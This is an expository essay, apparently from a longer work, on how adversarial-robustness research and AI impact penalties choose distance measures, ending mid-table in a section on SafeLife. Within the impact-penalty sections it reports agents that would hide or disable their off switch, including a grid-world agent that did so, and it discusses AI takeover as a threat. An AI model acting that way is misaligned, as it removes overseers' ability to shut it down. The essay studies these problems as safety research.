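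Networks still often misclassify colour pictures after much smaller changes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity distance of 8/255, or about 0.03, less than a third of the 0.1 that Sharif and colleagues used. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied 18 networks, and one of the more robust had a robust accuracy of only 71 per cent at that limit.

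They suggest a geometric reason. For each class, such as "cat", they generated pictures that a network assigned to it with more than 90 per cent confidence, and measured in how many independent directions those pictures vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

(λ1 + λ2 + … + λD)² / (λ1² + λ2² + … + λD²)

Each λ is the variance of the pictures in one direction. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the ratio can be at most 3,072. The ratio was about 10 for natural pictures of one class, and another measure gave about 20. It was about 3,060 for the pictures that an ordinary network confidently put in one class, and nearly all of those pictures looked like noise to people.

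A set of pictures that extends in almost every direction comes close to every point in the space. In a simplified model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set is (D − d)/6 plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. The closer d is to D, the smaller the change needed to make the network classify a picture of a dog as "cat". Consistent with this, networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions. This is a correlation, since none of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. Even for the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250, far above that of natural pictures. In a few classes where the ratio was lower, such as "horse" and "dog", the generated pictures started to look like the animals.

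*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies large, plainly visible changes that fall outside the ball but leave a network's answer the same. The change must exceed some limit and the label must stay correct, which reverses both conditions of the usual test. On CIFAR-10, networks kept the original label with almost full confidence for pictures at an l2 distance of 16. In a pilot study, people recognised 85 per cent of the unaltered pictures but only about 8 per cent of those at that distance, where they usually said they could not tell. The pilot had only five participants and 12 judgments at that distance, so the 8 per cent is a rough figure, but the drop is too large to be an accident.

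Random noise of the same size also made the pictures unrecognisable to people, so only the network's certainty was striking. Training it to be robust against small changes did not help. A network with a robust accuracy of 45 per cent kept its answers as reliably as an undefended one. Some of the rotated pictures that Sharif and colleagues describe, which have the same dimensions, are also at an l2 distance of about 16 from their originals. At that distance, one picture is obviously still a dog and another is coloured noise, so a classifier should keep its answer only for the dog.

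### The ball as a minimum test

Defenders of the norm ball can accept all of this and reply that the ball is a minimum test, not a definition of similarity, because a classifier that changes its answer when someone adds an invisible haze has a fault, whatever else similarity may involve. The test also has a clear answer, since either some picture in the ball gets a different label or none does. Tramèr and colleagues explain that researchers adopted the ball because the broader definition of an adversarial example is hard to work with. That definition requires someone to know the true label of every altered picture. The ball also gives the training method of Madry and colleagues a definite set of pictures to search.

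For small limits, the reply is convincing. Gilmer and colleagues, among the norm ball's sharpest critics, agree that a sufficiently small lp change is invisible and that there may be good reasons unrelated to security to study such changes. If a network fails on a picture that people can still read easily after a change of 8/255, it has made a mistake by anyone's standard. The results of Salvatore and colleagues show that it is still worth testing whether networks meet this minimum requirement.

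Checking every picture in a ball is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually try several attacks and report how often those attacks fail. A better attack can reveal that a classifier was weaker than it seemed. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that turned out to be less robust than first reported. A certificate avoids this problem, but as the 87 per cent example shows, it can prove the wrong property if the ball is too large.

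The reply also works better for testing a classifier than for training one, because training against a small ball changes what the classifier learns and can harm it. Tramèr and colleagues found that, on their altered digits, even networks trained with l-infinity limits below 0.1 made more invariance errors than an ordinary network. Someone who trains a classifier to pass the minimum test therefore needs to check separately that it still responds to changes that matter.

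Passing the test is also weak evidence that a system is secure. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed what real attackers have to preserve when they alter or create an input, and in their examples attackers are rarely limited to changes within the norm ball.

| What the input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look the same as a given original | No convincing case found |
| Keep the content of a given original | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
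| Avoid arousing suspicion | A disguise that must also get past human guards |
| Carry some required content | Spam that must still advertise something |
| Nothing in particular | A face shown to a stolen phone |

Cropping a picture changes almost every pixel, but people who watch an illegal stream don't mind it. Neither does someone who posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it and wants to evade a filter. A filter that is robust inside a norm ball may do little to protect the person in the picture. Road signs are a common example in research on small changes, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking a stop sign over is easier than altering it subtly. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

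A shared limit such as 8/255 is therefore a convention for ranking research methods, like the cost limit of 25 in the robot benchmarks. It becomes a value judgment when a company or public authority relies on the test for a working system, because choosing the norm and limit then means choosing which attacks to guard against, and so whom to protect. A limit large enough to allow changes that turn one digit into another is a mistake rather than a value judgment.

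### Six experts and the noise on a ballot

In most American elections, voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots and a machine determines whether each bubble is marked. Some researchers have proposed using neural networks for this, which raises the question of how much printed noise a bubble can have before a person would notice it. There was no customary limit on noise for ballot images, as there was for CIFAR-10.

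In Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the researchers made this judgment themselves. They considered an l-infinity change of 8/255 unnoticeable on a screen and 16/255 unnoticeable on paper. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, asked a panel of six US election security experts instead. The experts looked at printed examples with different amounts of noise and decided by majority vote which levels counted as imperceptible. For pictures of 40 by 50 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, the study adopted these levels:

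| Norm | Level treated as imperceptible | Next level tested |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| l2 | 2 | 3 |
| l1 | 20 | 200 |
| l0 | 1 pixel | 10 pixels |

Asking a panel is better than relying on the researchers' own impression, and under l-infinity it led to the same figure for printed ballots. But the result depends on who votes and how. With a majority rule, a noise level can count as imperceptible even if two of the six experts see it. The result also depends on which levels are offered, since under l1 the panel could not choose anything between 20 and 200.

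The relevant viewers at a polling station are the voters, who differ in eyesight and may be reading in poor light. Experts looking for noise will probably spot more of it than a voter trying to fill in a bubble, and a voter who sees a faint smudge may blame bad printing. The panel's limits may therefore be too low for testing a ballot reader, which could pass at 16/255 and still miscount ballots with slightly more noise that few voters would question.

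Raising the limit may hurt other voters, because a machine trained to ignore more noise may also ignore faint marks that people meant as votes, such as those of someone with a weak grip or a dry pen. The correct reading of such a mark doesn't always depend on facts alone. Mahmood and colleagues note that the rules for interpreting checkmarks, crosses and lightly filled bubbles vary between municipalities. The same light mark could be a vote in one town and not in another, so a norm ball whose images all have the same true label in one town may include images with different labels in the other.

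The panel also judged particular printed examples, but a norm ball contains many pictures that nobody printed. The l1 limit of 20, which counts as imperceptible, allows 20 pixels to switch fully from white to black. Under l0, however, the study rejected 10 changed pixels and settled on a limit of 1. The noise in the printed examples was apparently spread out or faint enough to escape notice, but the l1 formula does not require that of every picture within the limit.

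## Perceptual distances and whose eyes they model

A perceptual distance is a formula meant to predict how different any two pictures look to people, including pictures no panel has seen. With a reliable one, researchers could test a classifier against any change people cannot see, however large in pixel values. But people see differently, so whoever builds the formula has to choose whose judgments it should match.

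### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, dates from 2004 and compares two pictures one small window at a time. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, give the formula as a product of three fractions:

SSIM = [(2μμ₀ + C1) / (μ² + μ₀² + C1)] · [(2σσ₀ + C2) / (σ² + σ₀² + C2)] · [(cov + C3) / (σσ₀ + C3)]

The first fraction compares the average brightness of the two windows, μ and μ₀. The second compares their contrast, measured by the standard deviations σ and σ₀. The third uses the covariance, cov, to check whether the light and dark areas fall in the same places. C1, C2 and C3 are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

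Suppose a window has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If we brighten every pixel by 20, the pattern stays the same and the score is about 0.98. If we instead swap light and dark around the average, so that 110 becomes 90, the score falls to about −1, even though both changes have the same l2 norm.

SSIM is a poor measure of similarity when part of an image moves. If the window being compared contains stripes one pixel wide, shifting them by one pixel swaps light and dark, although a person would see the same stripes.

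### LPIPS and its judges

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, relies on networks that have learned to recognise objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record what several of its layers compute. Each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, or features, at each.
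2. Rescale the list at every position so that its l2 norm is 1.
3. Subtract one picture's features from the other's and multiply each difference by a weight for that feature.
4. Square the results and add them up at each position, average over the positions in a layer, and sum over the layers.

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/N_l) · Σ_i ‖w_l ⊙ (y_li − y⁰_li)‖²

Here l runs over the layers and i over the N_l positions in a layer, y and y⁰ are the rescaled features, w holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose one distorted picture differs from the original by 0.3 in an edge feature and 0.1 in a colour feature, and a second differs by 0.1 in the edge feature and 0.3 in the colour feature. The two are equally far from the original if the weights are equal, but with weights of 2 for edges and 0.5 for colour, the first is at a distance of about 0.36 and the second about 0.06.

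The weights come from choices made by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each choice, a worker saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. The team collected about 484,000 choices, each taking about three seconds, and had no control over the workers' screens or lighting.

Zhang and colleagues cite Goodman and ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. They used small patches partly so that judges would pay less attention to what a picture means. In a second test, they showed people two patches for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Measures that predicted people's choices well also tended to predict which patches people confused, with a correlation of 0.93. So there seems to be a fact about how different two small patches look at a glance,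 even if there is none about how similar two people or two rooms are.

On average, people agreed with other people's choices 73.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Distances based on three recognition networks, before any weights were fitted, matched people's choices 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for both l2 and SSIM. Fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing programs. Most of LPIPS's success therefore comes from features that networks learned while naming objects in photographs, with rather little coming from the human judgments.

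Those features may not be necessary. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) proposes a simpler alternative and cites evidence that networks with better classification performance can match human judgments of similarity less closely.

### Changes that people only just notice

Sen and colleagues tested several measures without having to decide in advance how large a change must be for people to see it. If a measure matches human vision, all versions of a picture that people can only just tell apart from the original should be at the same distance from it.

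They recruited 68 Mechanical Turk workers and kept the results of the 42 who passed strict attention checks. Each worker saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until it became just noticeable. The ten kinds of change included altered boxes, scattered dots and noise from two standard attacks. The table gives some of the median distances at which workers noticed a change.

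| Measure and picture | One kind of change | Another kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| l1, panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | attack noise: 1,068,581 |
| l2, macaw | attack noise: 1,049 | every pixel: 4,402 |
| l-infinity, cat | large square: 12 | small rectangle: 35 |
| Deep features, macaw | 288 scattered red values: 1.8 | attack noise: 13.6 |

Changing s values by the same amount a gives an lp norm of a·s^(1/p), wherever those values are in the picture. But people noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a median strength of 37, compared with 62 when the same number of values were scattered at random. No choice of p can account for this difference, because the norm doesn't depend on where people look.

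SSIM also failed the test, as did the earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness values must shift to make one picture's distribution of values match the other's. The version tested ignores position entirely, so the distance between a picture and a copy with all its pixels shuffled would be zero. The l3 norm came closest to matching people's judgments, though it still varied a lot. The study used only three pictures and took its deep features from a single layer of one network, so it does not rule out LPIPS. It does undermine the habitual use of pixel norms. Of 32 papers on attacks that the team surveyed, 27 used these norms, half of them because other papers had.

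### Training against a perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm ball with the set of pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, searches this set for the picture on which the classifier does worst, adjusts the classifier to handle it, and repeats. They used LPIPS without the weights fitted to human choices, so they did not need to collect such choices.

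They tested networks on photographs from 100 classes with five attacks: l2 changes, l-infinity changes, small shifts of pixels, recolouring, and changes to a JPEG file's compressed data. In the third column, a photograph counts as a success only if the network withstands all five attacks on it.

| Trained against | Unaltered photographs | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
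| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The method more than doubled the best result against the five attacks without training on any of them, which is good evidence that a better distance makes protection carry over to new kinds of change. But its accuracy was still poor, at 32.5 per cent, and the team's own attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent. Training on l-infinity changes alone protected better against those changes, with 55.7 per cent accuracy compared with 45.0. The threat model leaves out stickers and similar patches because people can see them.

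To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of pictures for one second each. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. But averages over attacks can hide large errors on single pictures. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures with human ratings picture by picture, for attacks that recolour or redraw a photograph. The measure that matched people most consistently rarely had a correlation above 0.3.

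### Fooling the measure itself

LPIPS is built from a neural network, so an attacker can fool it much as one fools a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took cases in which LPIPS and five human judges had all rated the same patch as closer to an original. They then tried to alter that patch slightly so that LPIPS would rate the other one as closer. This worked in 64 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the attack, and the most successful attack changed a single pixel. The plain l2 distance reversed its rating less often, in 24 to 43 per cent of cases, but it had matched human judgments less often before the attacks. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible, so these figures also depend on what the two of them could see.

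Newer measures have the same weakness. *LipSim* (2023) reports that a tiny change halved the agreement between people and DreamSim, a learned measure, and that a larger one reduced it to zero. Fitting networks to brain data does not remove the problem. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) studies networks that predict brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Changes too small for people to see greatly altered the predictions, though less so in networks trained to be robust.

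If a website uses a perceptual distance to catch copies of copyrighted pictures, someone can get a stolen photograph past the filter by making an invisible change to it, and the photographer loses the income.

### What "imperceptible" assumes about the viewer

People notice some image changes at the customary limit of 8/255 and miss others. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people looked at bird photographs and correctly identified altered ones more than 80 per cent of the time at that limit. In a smaller study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people spotted only 27.4 per cent of altered pictures at a limit of 8, presumably on the same scale. Both groups knew that some pictures had been altered. The studies used different attacks and different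 pictures, which the limit doesn't account for.

The choice of viewers also matters. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Pictures altered by each of the six attacks scored clearly lower than real ones, although earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible. The median participant was 29, and the team excluded people with colour blindness as likely to miss recoloured areas.

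That makes sense for exposing weak attacks, but it is a poor basis for protecting a colour-blind operator who checks a classifier's work. Suppose an attacker shifts the red of a warning label towards green. People with full colour vision notice, so the change falls outside the "imperceptible" set and nobody tests the classifier on it. The operator doesn't notice the change, so neither the testing nor the operator's check catches the attack.

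Other studies have used narrower groups. All 28 judges in *IAP* (2025), which tests a nearly invisible patch, had a background in machine learning. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) asked 32 people aged 23 to 35, most of them men, how realistic some damaged traffic signs looked. They viewed 256-by-256-pixel images with no time limit. A 70-year-old driver passing a sign in the rain has a second or two to look at it, and might accept damage that these judges would find suspicious.

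### The radiologist and the lay viewer

Medical images show why no single kind of viewer can serve as the standard. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) states the usual assumption that a change human observers cannot perceive leaves the image's content unaltered. But a lay viewer may see no difference between two mammograms when one contains a few tiny specks of calcium that make a radiologist suspect cancer. If lay viewers set the limit for which changes count as imperceptible, engineers may train the classifier to ignore those specks, and a patient's cancer may go undetected.

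Radiologists are the better judges here, but they also miss fakes. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a neural network to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from others. Five breast radiologists, with experience ranging from under a year to 14 years, identified between 29 and 71 per cent of the fakes. A diagnostic classifier correctly detected cancer in 44 of the original images, but classified 42 of them as healthy after the signs were removed.

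In a sense, the classifier read those 42 pictures correctly, since they no longer showed the cancer, but it was wrong about the patients. A radiologist may also see that an image shows no tumour without noticing that the image is fake. The right question for a diagnostic system is therefore closer to "would the diagnosis change?" than to "can an expert tell that someone changed this?" *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* takes the first approach. Ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 mammography exams, each exam blurred to a different degree for each radiologist, so the researchers could see when blurring affected the diagnosis.

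Even this standard fails if a classifier learns to detect early cancers that no radiologist can see. A change that erases the evidence would be invisible to everyone but would still matter to the patient, and only a biopsy or a later scan could settle the correct label.

### When nobody looks

Sen and colleagues point out that requiring changes to be imperceptible assumes that someone inspects each picture before it reaches the classifier. Many systems have no such inspector. A thief with a stolen phone or an intruder at an unguarded door can wear absurdly patterned glasses to fool the face recognition, so testing only imperceptible changes does little to protect the phone or the building.

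When no person checks the pictures, imperceptibility is the wrong standard, because the system's purpose requires its designers to know what an intruder can do and whether the right answer stays the same. If a person does check them, visibility matters again, but how much to rely on that person's attention at the end of a night shift is still a value judgment.

### Equal radius, unequal protection

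When every picture has the same radius, an attacker can damage some pictures more than others. Suppose the edge of an eyelid differs from the skin around it by 100 brightness steps out of 255 in a well-lit photograph, and by 20 in a dim photograph of someone with darker skin. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8 steps can reduce either difference by 16, 8 on each side of the edge, which is 16 per cent of the first difference and 80 per cent of the second.

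Training can widen such gaps. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by up to the usual limit of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 67 per cent for cars and 17 per cent for cats. On unaltered pictures it scored 93 and 65 per cent, a gap they did not find in ordinarily trained networks. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, looked at groups of people as well as classes of objects. They estimated how far each picture was from the nearest one the network would label differently, and compared the share of each group's pictures beyond a given distance. In almost all cases some group was easier to attack, and in some face datasets that group was defined by race or gender.

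Later work connects the gap to the radius. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) found that training with a larger radius increased the differences in robust accuracy between classes. *CFA* (Wei et al., 2023) adjusted the training radius for each class and improved both overall robustness and fairness, so part of the gap is a technical fault that better training can fix.

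A defender of the common radius can argue that the problem lies in the data rather than the metric. Cats vary more in shape and pose than cars and look a lot like dogs, and many face collections contain few pictures of some groups. This argument has some merit, and Nanda and colleagues attribute the differences both to the data and to the complicated boundaries that networks learn. But a shortage of pictures cannot explain the result for cats, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class.

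Both explanations hold for the dim photograph. Better lighting would strengthen the edge and protect the person without changing the metric. Testing the photograph with a smaller radius would improve its score but would not protect the person, since a real attacker would not keep to the smaller limit.

Even with the best available data and training, someone may still have to choose between groups. One version of a face-recognition lock might withstand attacks on 67 per cent of one group's pictures and 17 per cent of another's, an average of 42 per cent if the groups are the same size. Another version might withstand attacks on 40 per cent of each group's pictures, which is a lower average. A company that reports only the average will choose the first version, leaving the second group with the locks that are easiest to break.

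## How impact penalties measure change in the world

Some safety methods aim to limit side effects, the changes an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. To do this, they need a distance between two states of a place, such as a room, a factory or a stretch of river. Researchers have no agreed way to describe such a place, as they do for pictures, which they compare by their pixels.

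*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room when a vase of water is in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. An impact penalty replaces the list with one general term that grows the more the agent changes the world.

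### Reward minus λ times deviation

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals:

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has reached, and b is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference into a number, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of deviation. Some papers write β or μ instead of λ. As in the example of the child's toys, the baseline may be the starting state or the state that would have resulted without the agent's actions.

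In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer penalizing irreversible changes to forbidding them, because a cooking robot forbidden to make any could never make an omelette. With a penalty, the reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Both results depend on λ, the weight on the penalty, which sets how much the task counts relative to everything else.

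### Distances between whole states

The simplest deviation measure is the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this approach very naive and warn that such distances may depend heavily on how the state is described. They give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as constant or as constantly changing.

If the description of a room records the blade angle of a running fan, the fan keeps moving the room away from its starting state, and a robot can lower its penalty by stopping the blades near their original position. If the description records only whether the fan is on, stopping it counts as a change and is penalized. On a hot day, the second description is better for the person in the room.

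Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the problem that, physically, every action changes the whole future a little. It matters little if the atoms of the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been. What people want, they write, is "no important impact". They propose to describe the world by millions or billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these features have the same values. One of their penalties is

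R = max over v of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

where v is a combination of feature values. This is an l-infinity norm, because only the largest difference counts.

The features that an impact penalty tracks don't have to matter to anybody. They are chosen in the hope that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. This is a sensible way to detect sweeping changes, but it can miss smaller harms. For example, a robot could injure a cleaner without measurably affecting a feature such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

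The choice of norm matters too. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and the AI shifts the world to a different million equally likely ones. R is then one in a million, although none of the original combinations can happen any more. Under l1, the distance would be 2, the largest possible. The maximum works much better if the AI forces one combination, whose probability then rises towards 1. Armstrong and Levinstein expect a powerful, unconstrained AI to narrow the future in roughly this way, and they mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

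Using probabilities also keeps chance outcomes from counting as impact. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this decides a very close election. They don't want that to count as high impact, since any number of trivial events could have swung the result. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that predicts in great detail may foresee that merely moving around will change the weather, and will then find that all its actions have a large impact. Such an agent does nothing if λ is high, and if λ is low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage.

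### Relative reachability

A plain distance between states also gives much the same score whether the agent has moved a box or wedged it permanently in a corner. Later measures therefore compare what the agent can still bring about from each state.

Some ways of counting an agent's options measure its impact poorly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising empowerment, which measures in bits how precisely an agent's actions can determine what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. But if someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, empowerment is at its maximum, even if the notes affect nothing.

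Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

The reachability of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number up to 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; b), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But it hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over every state in the set of states S:

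d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y in S. If the agent moves a chair so that a state ten steps away becomes twelve steps away, that state contributes a loss of 0.018. If the agent instead breaks a vase that is intact in that state, the loss is 0.90.

Giving every state the same weight is not neutral, because the number of states depends on how finely someone has described each object. Suppose a household robot's description of its surroundings contains only a blind resident's cane, which is intact or broken, and an ornament that can stand in any of ten places on a shelf, for a total of 20 states. With γ = 1, snapping the cane puts the 10 states with an intact cane out of reach, a loss of 0.5. Gluing the ornament to the shelf puts 18 states out of reach, a loss of 0.9. The loss is larger for the ornament only because the designer listed more positions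 for it than conditions for the cane.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value some states much more than others. They suggest weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Each goal is a reward function that the agent does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. For goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing.

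Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The penalty is an l1 distance between two lists of attainable values. In the experiments, each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the designers did not state which outcomes they preferred.

Penalising an agent for becoming better at something, as well as worse, discourages it from interfering with its off switch. An agent that expects people to switch it off could hide or disable the switch, which would increase what it can achieve on almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down.

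Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation belong to one family, which Krakovna and colleagues write as

d(s; b) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

V_x is the value of a state by some standard x, w_x is the weight of that standard, and f determines whether the penalty counts only losses in value or all changes. The designer can choose the weights and f separately.

### One broken vase, several totals

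For example, a robot might break a vase while mopping a floor. The attainable value of the goal "vase intact" would then fall from 10 to 0, and that of "clean floor" would rise from 2 to 5.

| Rule | Vase | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes, equal weights | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Losses only, equal weights | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All changes, floor counts four times | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| All changes, vase counts a tenth | 1 | 3 | 4 |

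The rule that counts all changes penalizes a cleaner floor as much per unit as a broken vase. The robot would receive a penalty of 3 for cleaning the floor even if the vase survived.

Weights can also reverse the choice, as with the tidying robot. Suppose another route spares the vase but muddies the floor, which adds a penalty of 2 if only losses count. The robot will take the muddy route under equal weights, but it will break the vase if the vase counts only a tenth as much. Someone who inherited the vase may well want different weights from someone with a crawling baby.

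A change of units can shift these weights by accident, as it did for the damage bill. If we double all the rewards for the vase goal, the best way to pursue it stays the same, but the first total becomes 23. Turner and colleagues divide by the total attainable value partly to remove arbitrary units. This works when all goals change scale by the same factor, but not when only one changes.

In the original example, the penalty after division is 13/12, or about 1.08. If mopping earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.67, the robot's net reward is about 0.27, so it will break the vase if the only alternative is to do nothing. If λ is above about 0.92, it will leave the floor dirty.

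### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, try to derive a measure from a reason for caring about side effects in the first place. Side effects matter, they argue, because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks:

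bonus(s) = λ · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)]

Each future task i is to reach a particular state. N_i(s) is the number of steps this takes from s, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. F(i) is set to the same value for every task, so every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise.

This version rewards unwanted interference. In a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, the agent takes the sushi away, because it could not carry out any future task involving the sushi once someone had eaten it. The remedy compares the agent with an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline, and gives the bonus only when both have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the bonus depends on γ^max(n, n′). The agent then gains nothing by saving the sushi, since the second agent cannot recover what has been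 eaten.

In a deterministic environment, this derivation gives relative reachability. The baseline would earn a bonus of γ^n′, and the agent's bonus is lower by max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n), which is the loss in the earlier formula. The derivation therefore gives relative reachability a rationale, but it also shows that equal weights imply a future task is as likely to require the vase in pieces as the vase full of flowers.

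### Tests in grid worlds

Researchers first compared these measures in grid worlds, which are simulated rooms a few squares across. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short path that pushes the box into a corner, where it will stay, or a slightly longer path that leaves the box movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting state. In the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the simple penalty for losing the baseline was therefore the same for both paths, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer path, whichever baseline the researchers used.

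Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which included an off switch and a person pacing back and forth. The table leaves out two other tests, which mainly concern the baseline.

| Penalty | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids the person | Leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, losses only | yes | yes | no |
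| Attainable utility, all changes | yes | yes | yes |

Penalizing losses and penalizing all changes led to different results in the off-switch test, as the theory predicts. But the penalty on all changes succeeded only when the agent could plan ahead with a model of its world. An agent that learned the same penalty without a model disabled the switch, because comparing single steps made the change look small. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two penalties, but noted that penalizing all changes can also hinder useful ones.

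The result for the person may not carry over to real collisions. In this grid world, an agent that bumps into the person removes them from the map, which changes how well the agent can achieve many random goals. A real collision might bruise someone but leave every state of the room as reachable as before.

The future-task experiments counted side effects per episode, including in puzzles where the agent has to collect coins without trapping boxes.

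| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximated by a network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start stops working once the task requires something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The future-task reward did not have this problem, but calculating it exactly took too much computation even for a puzzle with three boxes.

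### A larger test

SafeLife is a much bigger environment, with billions of possible states. It is based on the Game of Life, in which grid cells come alive or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced it, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

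*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. An agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps. A network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which served as the reward for the auxiliary goal. The paper compared the attainable utility penalty with no penalty and with a penalty based on l1 distance from the starting state.

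| Task | Attainable utility, compared with no penalty | Plain distance, compared with attainable utility |
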